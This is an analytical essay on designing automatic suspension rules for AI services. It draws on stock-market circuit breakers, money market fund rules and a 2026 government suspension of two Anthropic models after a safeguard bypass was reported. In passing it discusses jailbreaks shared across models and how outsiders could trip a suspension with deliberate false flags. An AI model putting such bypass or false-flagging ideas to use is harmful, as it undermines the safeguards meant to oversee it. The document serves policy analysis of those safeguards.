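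No-blame reporting avoids this problem by keeping some reports out of the count. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to a NASA programme that removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system of this kind for AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely collect near-miss reports. Under such a system, an engineer who noticed that a classifier had been missing a type of attack could tell outsiders without bringing the service closer to suspension.

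The drawback is that nothing in those reports can trigger a suspension, however alarming it is. An operator could also describe a real violation as a near miss to keep it out of the count, so someone outside the company would need to check a sample of the reports against the logs.

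## Whether an approaching threshold speeds up its own breach

Users can set off a suspension rule without trying to manipulate it. If they expect a service to go offline soon, they may hurry to finish their work, and the extra activity may push the count over the threshold. This is the magnet effect, in which an approaching threshold prompts behaviour that makes reaching it more likely.

The idea comes from stock markets. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who would normally spread their sales over time will sell early if a trading halt looks likely, because they fear they won't be able to sell later. Later research hasn't settled how often this happens. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found mixed results, partly because market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have studied individual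 stocks or futures.

### How a halt can make prices fall faster

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a model in which nobody panics or has secret information. A draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) contains a worked example.

The example covers one stock on one trading day. Optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, and their view of the stock is correct. Pessimists own the rest and expect the stock to lose about 2 percent of its value by the evening. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than they could with their own money. News moves the stock's underlying value by about 3 percent on a typical day. If the price falls 5 percent from its starting price, the market closes for the rest of the day.

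Without a halt, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth, so it stays close to the optimists' view. The optimists can borrow safely because they can sell a little stock after each piece of bad news.

Investors can't sell once the market closes. One with debts could lose everything before trading resumes, so the optimists have to pay off their loans by the time it closes. The pessimists, who had been betting against the stock, now have to hold it, and they will do so only at a price they consider fair. The price at closure therefore drops to the pessimists' valuation, however little of the wealth they own.

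Investors can foresee the effects of a halt, so the optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because a halt is nearer. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is 6 percent, almost twice what it would be without a halt, and the price can be up to 1.2 percent lower than it would be without one. Three quarters of the way through, volatility at the threshold is 4.5 percent and the price is at most 0.3 percent lower, because investors would be stuck with their positions for less time.

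The halt therefore makes a 5 percent fall more likely than it would be in the same market without a halt. The difference is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer. It is also larger when the pessimists are poorer, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation. A regulator who chose the threshold using records from before the rule existed would underestimate how often the price would reach it.

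A halt can still leave people better off, because it stops the pessimists from betting on a mistaken belief, which loses them money on average. In the published version, Chen and colleagues conclude that a halt can raise or lower overall welfare. It does more harm when people trade mainly to share risk and more good when they mainly speculate irrationally. The closest equivalent for an AI service is the share of use worth stopping, which is only one session in 100,000 in the running example.

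The researchers tested the model on data from 2013 to 2020 for E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts that follow the American stock index. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how they measured the distance between the market and the nearest threshold, which let them use ordinary days as well as the few days with halts. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and people traded more. These results fit the model. However, the distance also reflects how far the market has already fallen that day, and days with large falls are turbulent with or without a halt. Comparing similar falls in one market with and without the rule helps separate the two effects, and this became possible in China in 2016.

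### China, January 2016

China's main index, the CSI 300, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. In December the securities regulator announced automatic trading halts to calm the market. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

On Monday, January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. and trading paused. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index fell through 7 percent, which closed the market at 1:33. On Thursday it reached 5 percent at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and 7 percent at 9:58, almost as soon as trading resumed. The regulator withdrew the rule that day, after the market had lost more than 10 percent of its value in four trading days.

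*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, uses second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a threshold. In a comparison period without the rule, the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but its distance from that level had no significant effect on jumps. Near the thresholds, more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of standing offers to trade with them didn't change significantly, which is close to what we would expect if traders were rushing to get out before a halt.

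The same researchers found that further price falls did not become more likely near the threshold, though, and that ordinary volatility stayed about the same, although these would be more obvious signs of the effect. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, did find evidence of it in index and individual stock returns. Some of this evidence came from rising stocks. Individual Chinese stocks have a daily price ceiling, and a few reached theirs even during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards that ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. Bad news about the economy wouldn't easily explain why buyers hurried too, but the group of stocks was small.

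Bad news probably explains part of the fall. Jian and colleagues say there were no major economic shocks during those four days, but a survey of Chinese factories came out weak on January 4, and on January 7 the central bank set a lower rate for the yuan. Investors also expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end on January 8. These events could have brought the index down 5 percent, but they are a less convincing explanation for why it twice lost another 2 percent within minutes of reopening.

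Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, offer a different explanation, in which the threshold was too tight. In their model, some investors sell early in case a shock hits later and everyone wants to sell at once. Selling early is normally risky, because many others may do the same and push the price down, and because the shock may never come. A tight threshold reduces the potential loss by limiting how far the price can fall. This makes selling early too attractive when a later shock is possible but unlikely. When a later shock is moderately likely, many investors sell early anyway, and a tight threshold helps by stopping them.

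### The American halts of March 2020

The American rule stopped trading for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' own review of the halts, argues against a magnet effect. On March 11 the index fell 6.07 percent without reaching 7. On each of the four halt days it fell further after trading resumed, with declines of between 8.01 and 12.18 percent at the day's low, but never reached the next threshold at 13. The group inferred that the market had settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. It drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, because it had no data.

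This is reasonable evidence about the 13 percent threshold but weak evidence about the 7 percent one. A fall after a halt doesn't show whether traders rushed to sell before it. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. Index futures had already fallen to their overnight limit, so most of the selling pressure had built up before the stock market opened. The index slid during the day only on March 18, from about 10:45 a.m. to 12:56 p.m. The group was also made up of people from the exchanges that run the rule, and six large trading and investment firms advised it.

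Other researchers disagree about the same four days. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than panicking.

Both could be right. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined nine halts in six countries that month. Price movements sped up considerably before the limit and traders behaved more alike, but in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable in other ways. The paper's simulation of many individual traders reproduced this pattern. Buyers may have stepped back, rather than sellers rushing in, since a price can fall quickly on light trading if nobody wants to buy. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found more trading near the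 threshold, so their mechanism doesn't fit these halts well.

The findings therefore conflict partly because researchers define a magnet effect differently. A researcher who looks at returns may find one where another who looks at volume or volatility does not. The halts also differ in how much they harm the people caught in them, and traders have little reason to rush to trade before a halt that lasts only minutes. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short interruptions on two large European trading venues and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, and falling prices even reversed, whether or not the exchange had disclosed the limit.

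The strongest cases for a magnet effect come from rules with a second threshold that was close to the first and shut the market for the day. China had such a rule in 2016, and the United States had one on October 27, 1997. That afternoon, trading stopped for half an hour after the market fell 4.54 percent. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the market reached the second threshold, at about 7 percent. The MWCB Working Group, which rejects a magnet effect for 2020, reports a belief in the industry that the closeness of the 1997 thresholds and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. Three days in two countries can't prove a magnet effect, but they fit the model, in which the damage depends on how long people expect to be unable to trade.

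### Money market funds

Money market funds are a cleaner example because a published number, rather than a price, triggered the restriction. These funds pool cash from companies and households, lend it out for short periods and normally let investors withdraw on any day. From 2016, American rules let some funds charge up to 2 percent on withdrawals or block them for up to ten business days once the fund's weekly liquid assets (those it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 percent of the total. Each fund published this share daily.

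Over two weeks in March 2020, investors withdrew roughly 30 percent of the money in institutional prime funds, which serve large investors and lend mainly to companies and banks. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that money left faster from funds whose share of liquid assets was closer to the 30 percent threshold. Investors had other reasons to want cash, but general fear of the pandemic doesn't explain why distance from the threshold mattered so much. Each withdrawal also used up liquid assets, which moved the fund closer to the threshold for everyone who stayed.

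No fund blocked withdrawals, so the possibility alone seems to have been enough to prompt the outflows. The threshold also led some managers to sell longer-term assets at poor prices rather than use the liquid assets they held for this kind of emergency. The outflows slowed after the Federal Reserve stepped in.

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ended the funds' power to block withdrawals in this way and stopped tying fees to the 30 percent line. It also required funds to hold more liquid assets. Institutional prime funds now have to charge a fee on days of heavy withdrawals, based on the cost that departing investors impose on those who stay. The fee still has a threshold, but investors no longer have a lockout to escape by leaving early.

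### Whether AI users would rush

A rush can speed up a suspension only if people can see the threshold approaching, lose something when they are shut out, and change the measured quantity by rushing. All three conditions held for the money funds. For an AI service, each condition is weaker or depends on how the rule is designed.

AI users normally can't see the threshold coming, whereas anyone can watch a stock index fall. Even users who know the threshold can't tell how close it is without the operator's private running count of flagged events. An operator could start a rush before the suspension by publishing a live count for the sake of openness, or by warning business customers that a suspension was likely. Those customers would have good reason to want the warning. Publishing the count a week late would let outsiders check the operator's record without telling anyone when to hurry. News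 of a serious incident could also start a rush, though users would only be guessing how close the threshold was.

Losing access to an AI service is also usually less frightening than being unable to sell a stock. An investor stuck in a closed market owns something that may be losing value, while an AI user has no such asset and can often switch to another service. People with a deadline and companies whose own products depend on the model have more reason to worry, but many of these companies can't get their work done early, before a suspension. For example, a shop that uses a model to answer customers' questions can't answer them before they are asked. A company with a million documents to translate can work faster, up to whatever limit the operator sets on requests per minute.

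Misusers vary just as much. Someone who wants help that only one model can give has a strong reason to get it before a suspension, while someone who could use any of five models doesn't. Neither misusers nor honest users have the fund investor's reason to be first, since one person's early request doesn't leave less for others, except by moving the count closer to the threshold.

Whether a rush would move the measured quantity depends mainly on whether the rule uses a count or a rate. Suppose the service in the running example has 825 flags at 6 p.m. instead of the usual 757, and its traffic is spread evenly over the day. The count rule trips if flags reach 1,100 by midnight, and the rate rule trips if the whole day's flags exceed 0.11 percent of sessions. The table shows the chance of a suspension depending on who hurries during the last six hours.

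| Who hurries | Count rule | Rate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| Honest users, with 10 percent more sessions | 56 percent | 7 percent |
| Misusers, with twice as many attempts | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| Misusers, with ten times as many attempts | 45 percent | 45 percent |

Honest users who hurry affect the two rules as any other growth in traffic does. Their extra 25,000 sessions add about 25 false flags to the count, raising it more than a tenfold increase in misuse would. Under the rate rule, the extra sessions slightly lower the chance of a suspension. A longer window would also help. People who do tomorrow's work today use the service less tomorrow, so a weekly count would barely change.

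Misusers who hurry to act before a suspension raise both the count and the rate. The danger really has increased, so a suspension that follows isn't a false trip, but the expectation of a suspension helped cause the increase. No choice of rule removes this effect. It should be small while people can't see the count, and in this example misusers would have to hurry a great deal to make much difference.

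The operator may well delay the breach. An AI company, unlike anyone watching a stock index, could hold down its own count as the threshold approaches, as China's provinces seem to have done with accidental deaths. If users can't see the total, this seems a more likely response to a nearby threshold than a rush by users.

### Triggers based on volatility

Some researchers would change what triggers a halt. In *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024) modelled a market in which investors' expectation of a halt affects the price, and found that the threshold pulled the price towards it. Triggering the halt at a set level of volatility instead of a set price made the extra volatility before the halt less severe, which they present as a first step towards a better design. In Vereckey's article, Hui Chen, the lead researcher on *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*,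 suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of such trading as the market neared the threshold in March 2020. He also warns against thresholds that are tight compared with normal volatility, because the market would approach them often.

The equivalent rule for flagged events would be based on how unevenly the flags arrive, which can be measured simply by dividing the variance of the 24 hourly counts by their average. If flags arrive independently at a steady rate, this ratio is about 1, and in the running example it would exceed 2 on only about one day in 400. A threshold of 2 would therefore trip falsely about as often as a threshold of 1,100 flags a day.

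Honest users who hurry would mostly not trigger such a rule, because ten percent more traffic for six hours raises the measure only to about 1.1. The rule would also catch sudden bursts that the daily count misses. If 60 extra flags arrived in one hour, the measure would reach about 4.4, but the day's total would probably stay below 1,100.

However, it would miss a steady rise in misuse. An extra 27 flags every hour would raise the hourly counts without making them more uneven, so the measure would stay near 1. A falling market is dangerous partly because the movement is disorderly, but misuse can be just as harmful when it rises smoothly. The rule would also be easier to abuse, because an outsider would need only about 35 extra flags in a single hour for an even chance of causing a suspension, compared with 91 over a day under the count rule.

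The operator would also have to correct for the time of day. If traffic at the afternoon peak were three times the overnight low, the measure would be above 6 on an ordinary day. A rate rule is probably the better remedy for a magnet effect on an AI service because it needs no such correction, already handles honest users who hurry, and still responds when misuse rises steadily.

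## Whether one suspension causes others

Suspending one service can cause a cascade of suspensions. Many of its users switch to a rival, and if the rival has its own suspension rule, the extra load may trigger it. The users of both services then move to a third.

Several services can also go offline in the same week because they share a weakness, such as a jailbreak that works on all of them. Officials and companies may also suspend services because others have just done so, without having evidence of their own. Economists call this herding. A rule that tolerates extra traffic can prevent a cascade, but it doesn't address a shared weakness or herding.

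### Three services with the same rule

Suppose there are three services like the one in the running example. Each handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, averages 1,009 flags and goes offline at 1,100. The first goes offline at midnight, and its users split evenly between the other two. Each of those now has 1.5 million sessions and about 1,514 flags a day, so both will almost certainly reach 1,100, at around 5:30 p.m. if traffic is steady. All three are then offline, although no more people are misusing AI than the day before.

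A much smaller migration could do the same. If 18 percent of the first service's users moved, each of the other two would have a 50 percent chance of a suspension that day. Having more competitors would reduce the risk to each service, but one suspension would probably still lead to another. With twenty equal services, the loss of one adds about 5 percent to the traffic of each of the others, which raises each one's daily chance of a suspension from 0.2 percent to about 13 percent. The chance that at least one of the nineteen is suspended is then above 90 percent, compared with about 4 percent on an ordinary day.

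Limiting the share of sessions that are flagged prevents nearly all suspensions caused by an earlier one. At 1.5 million sessions, a limit of 0.11 percent allows 1,650 flags, and a service that averages 1,514 has about a 0.03 percent chance of reaching that number.

The exception is when a larger share of misusers than of other users moves to rival services. Suppose the first service went offline because real misuse had risen elevenfold, to 111 cases a day. The table shows the chance that a rival triggers the suspension rule the next day.

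| Who moves | Count rule | Rate rule |
|---|---|---|
| All users, split evenly | Almost 100 percent | 1 percent |
| Only misusers, split evenly | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| Only misusers, all to one rival | 61 percent at that rival | 61 percent at that rival |
| Honest users split evenly, misusers all to one rival | Almost 100 percent | 16 percent at that rival |

When a service is suspended, misusers may well switch to another more readily than other users do. Most people can wait a day for help with a spreadsheet, but someone planning an attack may go straight to the one other model that is capable enough. If their arrival triggers a suspension of the second service, it isn't a false trip, because the danger has moved there.

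A rate rule can also fail when the newcomers are harmless but unusual. For example, a classifier might flag programmers more often than people who write emails. If it wrongly flagged 0.127 percent of the newcomers' sessions instead of 0.1 percent, the larger service would have about an even chance of going offline.

### Retries and lasting overload

Users arriving from a suspended service can also overload another service's computers and take it offline without triggering any suspension rule. Software often makes the overload worse because programs usually resend failed requests.

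Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Above 100, it slows down so much that every answer arrives too late, and each program then resends its request once. Users displaced by another service's suspension push the load to 120 for a few minutes, and retries double it to 240. The new users then give up, but the usual 80 requests a second are still failing, so retries keep the load at 160 and the service stays overloaded with no more users than usual. It recovers only if the operator turns away enough traffic to leave fewer than 50 new requests a second.

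Engineers use the term metastable failure for an overload that continues after its original cause is gone. In 2022 Huang and colleagues found that such failures had caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, over about a decade. In the wider set of incidents they studied, retries were the most common reason the overload continued.

AI services return errors that prompt programs to retry. According to OpenAI (2026), requests to its coding tool Codex wrongly received a "too many requests" error code for just over two hours on the night of June 2, 2026. Well-written programs wait longer before each new attempt when they receive that code, while others resend immediately.

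Retries can directly trip a suspension rule that counts requests instead of sessions. If a classifier blocks a harmless request and the program resends it four times, the log contains five flagged events. If just 23 of the roughly 1,000 daily false flags came from such programs, their retries would add the roughly 91 flags needed for an even chance of a suspension. Counting each account at most once a day, a precaution against deliberate flagging, would also prevent this.

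The end of a suspension is also risky, because everyone may come back at once. An operator can let users back in gradually, much as a software circuit breaker in its half-open state lets through only a limited number of requests.

### The same weakness in several services

If somebody publishes a new jailbreak, people will probably try it on every chatbot they can find. Suppose this adds 100 flagged sessions to each of the three services on the same day. Each service then has about a 61 percent chance of being suspended under either rule, and all three are suspended on about 23 percent of such days. None of these suspensions caused another, so keeping the first service online would not have prevented the other suspensions.

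Traffic records should help tell the two patterns apart. In a cascade, the first service goes offline, traffic at the others rises, and then their counts rise. If the services share a weakness, their counts rise at about the same time, without a matching rise in traffic.

Services may also share software. If several operators use the same outside classifier and an update makes it more sensitive, all their counts jump at the same time. Operators can reduce this risk by using different classifiers, or by installing updates on different days so that the first operator affected can warn the others.

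### Herding

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of how sensible people can make a mistake by copying each other. In his example, 100 people choose between restaurants A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the people have a private tip that B is better. The one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person infers what that tip was, decides that it cancels out their own, and follows general opinion to A. Everyone else then chooses A too.

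Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a similar model in the same year, and theirs is easier to apply to suspensions. Suppose governments decide one after another whether to suspend an AI service, and each runs a private test that is right two times in three. The first two tests find danger, and both governments suspend the service. The third government's test finds nothing, but the government can infer that both earlier tests found danger, so it suspends the service too. Every later government is in the same position, so their decisions add no information. If the service is safe, the first two tests have a one-in-nine chance of both being wrong, and thirty governments could then suspend it because of those two errors.

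Herding requires that people see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. The resulting agreement is fragile because little evidence supports it, and one good published test could reverse it. An automatic suspension rule based only on a service's own flags can't cause herding, but a designer could introduce it by making a rival's suspension a trigger.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

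The closest real case began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

That week Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

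The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without government approval, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides give different reasons for the order. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously. According to the same article, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Nolan (2026) adds in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that media reports mentioned fears of unauthorised Chinese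 access.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The letter contained no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen evidence of only one narrow technique, which had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

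Anthropic's account is better documented, though it relies on the company's own tests of other models. The government's case, as reported, consists mostly of Kessler's testimony and statements by unnamed officials, and includes no test results.

The suspension lasted until July 1. During that time Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell officials about malicious use and help write the standards for later models.

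The case shows how hard it can be to limit the scope of a suspension. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because the operator couldn't separate the two groups in a few hours. People made every decision, so the case can't show how an automatic suspension rule would behave.

In this case, officials could stop at two models, whereas an automatic rule, applied literally, might have suspended the rest too. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that treating one as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That prediction is hard to fault if the rule is automatic. If one reported bypass were enough to trigger a suspension, nearly every large AI service would go offline as soon as somebody filed a report.

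### Where the users went

The best measurements come from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to models from many vendors. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's article, totals OpenRouter's traffic by vendor, in tokens. GLM is a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Week in June | Total traffic | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
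| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1 percent | 0 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7 percent | 0 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7 percent | 4.7 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6 percent | 6.7 percent | 4.5 percent |

The article concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the daily figures make it doubtful that the suspension was the cause. In the three days after the suspension, GLM's traffic was 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion, though two of those days were a weekend. It jumped only on June 16, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A new model that cheap would have attracted users even without the suspension. The article dates the launch to one day after the suspension, but it came four days after.

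Anthropic also kept most of its traffic. It handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, down from 6 trillion in the week Fable 5 was released but over a fifth more than the week before that. Many Fable 5 users probably went back to Anthropic's older models. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies depended on it yet.

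If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in that last week. By this estimate, about 1 trillion tokens went to other vendors, adding roughly 4 percent to their traffic. This is far less than the 50 percent in the three-service example, but under the count rule it would still raise the chance of a suspension from 0.2 percent to about 6 percent a day, which is about two in three over 18 days.

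These figures leave out ordinary subscribers, who may have moved in smaller numbers than OpenRouter's customers because switching models is harder for them. The other reports come from vendors and commentators. Kilo, which sells access to hundreds of models, says in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* that MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, was the third most popular among its users on OpenRouter after the suspension, but gives no earlier ranking for comparison. Willison (2026) wrote on July 12 that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable 5. The model was already back by then, so the uncertainty was about its future availability.

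A later suspension could move more people to rival services, and faster. Gartner advises companies to choose alternative models in advance. If many companies do so and automate the switch, their traffic could reach a rival within seconds. The traffic might also split unevenly, since many companies would probably pick the same second-best model.

### Whether other services strained

Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.8, was the most likely to be disrupted. IsDown (2026), which collects status notices from online services, lists errors on it 73 minutes after Anthropic's notice of the suspension. Four more notices named the model over the next five days, compared with six in the two weeks before the suspension. On June 16, about a tenth of requests to Opus 4.8 failed for over an hour, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026).

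The later errors could have come from Fable 5's users moving to other models, but Anthropic's models had already been failing often. IsDown lists at least one incident on 20 of the 25 days before the suspension and none on the weekend immediately after, when Fable 5's users had just lost access. The notices don't attribute the later errors to those users.

On June 16, Codex users saw messages that their model was "at capacity" for about 3.3 hours, one possible sign of strain at a rival (IsDown's *Codex "Selected Model is at Capacity" Error* (2026)). But Codex had also had errors on June 11, before the suspension, and OpenAI's notice did not link the June 16 errors to Fable 5.

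The best example of one chatbot's users overloading another came from a boycott. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT because OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on US defence networks. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store and went down for several hours on March 2. The AI Track's *Claude AI Down Twice in 24 Hours as Demand Surge Strains Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cited "unprecedented demand" over the previous week. This suggests that users leaving ChatGPT contributed to the outage, though ordinary growth may have too. Because ChatGPT was still running, these users could switch over several days, whereas a sudden suspension would give a rival less time to add computers.

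Simultaneous outages are weaker evidence that one suspension causes others. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a morning when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed, but the cause was unclear. On another occasion, the newspaper Mathrubhumi quoted a user on X who wondered whether people leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT.

Some outages are likely to overlap by chance. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that days of serious disruption to AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. No operator appears to have published an analysis tracing its own outage to a rival's suspension.

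### Whether other developers and governments followed

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI also limited a model at the administration's request. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). Mills reported on July 8 that the administration had lifted the restrictions. No one lost a service they were already using, because GPT-5.6 had not yet been released to the public.

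The same government made both decisions and had examined both models, so the second decision may not have been herding. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with them on the release since before the order against Anthropic (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). If this single source is right, the two restrictions had a common cause, and the first did not lead to the second.

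No other government is publicly known to have suspended an AI service in response. Herrera and Nolan report that many foreign governments had been clamouring for access to Mythos since April, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

The order may still affect what other companies do. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. A company that holds back a release for this reason has learned something about the regulator, not about whether its own model is dangerous, so it isn't herding.

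## Graded responses and human discretion

An operator could respond in smaller steps instead of suspending the whole service at once, or let a person decide before anything stops. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave AI companies an early list of possible responses, borrowing from how security teams handle computer break-ins. The responses fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. A company can combine them, and either a person or an automatic trigger can impose them.

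### The argument for stopping at once

The argument for an abrupt automatic stop is that harm can occur before humans finish their review, that operators under commercial pressure will delay, and that a binding rule removes their option to do so.

O'Brien and colleagues accept the point about speed for some harms. A filter has to block the design of a new pathogen automatically, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. Theft of a model's weights is just as hard to reverse.

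But both examples involve a single event, and a daily count is much slower. In the running example (a million sessions and about 1,009 flags a day, with a threshold of 1,100), the count takes most of a day to reach the threshold. Suppose misuse has risen elevenfold, to 111 cases a day, and staff then need 20 minutes to decide how to respond. In that time there will be about 1.5 more attempts at misuse, and the classifier catches nine in ten. If the service blocks what the classifier catches, stopping it for those 20 minutes would interrupt nearly 14,000 sessions to prevent an average of 0.15 cases. A sudden stop can also warn an attacker. Security staff sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to identify them and learn how to keep them out.

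The premise that companies will delay a shutdown is more convincing. A shutdown can break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, so a cautious company may lose business to a careless one. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once many other products rely on a model. However, part of the pressure to delay comes from the size of the measure, so a manager who can slow down a single feature has much less reason to wait than one who can only shut down everything.

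A rule can help even an operator with good intentions. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that plans not to protect a flood plain so that nobody will build there. Once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice, and people who foresee this build anyway. An operator could likewise sincerely plan to suspend its service at 1,100 flags, then find a good reason to continue when it reaches that number.

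The rule removes that choice only if the operator can't change it. An operator that trains the classifier, sets the threshold and controls the off switch has only made its choice earlier. To make a response more binding, O'Brien and colleagues suggest building it into the software, or backing it with public commitments or penalties. But a binding rule applies even when it gives the wrong result, and it doesn't cover dangers its designers didn't foresee. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want people to be able to act when no threshold has been reached.

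Giving more people the power to stop the service also prevents a reluctant manager from keeping it running alone. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to pause production. Amazon lets customer support staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

### Slowing use and disabling features

Limiting how fast people can use a service works best when the harm depends on volume, and would do little against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods. Some of the agents then take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers in critical fields, such as emergency services.

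A false trip then makes most users wait, so fewer of them leave for a rival, and an outsider gains less by flooding the service with false flags. However, the measure interferes with a rule based on the number of flags. If the operator halves its traffic, the count falls to about 505 flags a day even though the share of dangerous sessions is the same, so the rule would lift the restriction too early. A rule based on the flag rate would avoid this problem.

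An operator can also disable one capability, such as web browsing, running code or retraining the model on a customer's own data. A false trip then affects only the people who use that feature. If those users account for 5 percent of sessions and all move, split evenly, to two rivals of the same size as the original service, each rival's traffic grows by 2.5 percent. Under a count rule, each rival's daily chance of suspension rises from 0.2 percent to about 2 percent. If the whole service went offline instead, each rival would almost certainly be suspended.

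The main weakness of graded responses is that they can be gamed. A limit on one feature is easier to trigger with false flags than a full suspension, and it may leave misusers another route to the same result, such as asking for code as text and running it themselves. The operator could also reclassify sessions to protect a profitable feature.

### Fable 5's fallback

A fallback lets people keep working with a less capable model, which makes sense when only the strongest model is dangerous. Fable 5's visible safeguards work this way. Besides cybersecurity and biology, they cover chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure was an average, and the share depends on what people ask. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis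 recorded a fallback on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index.

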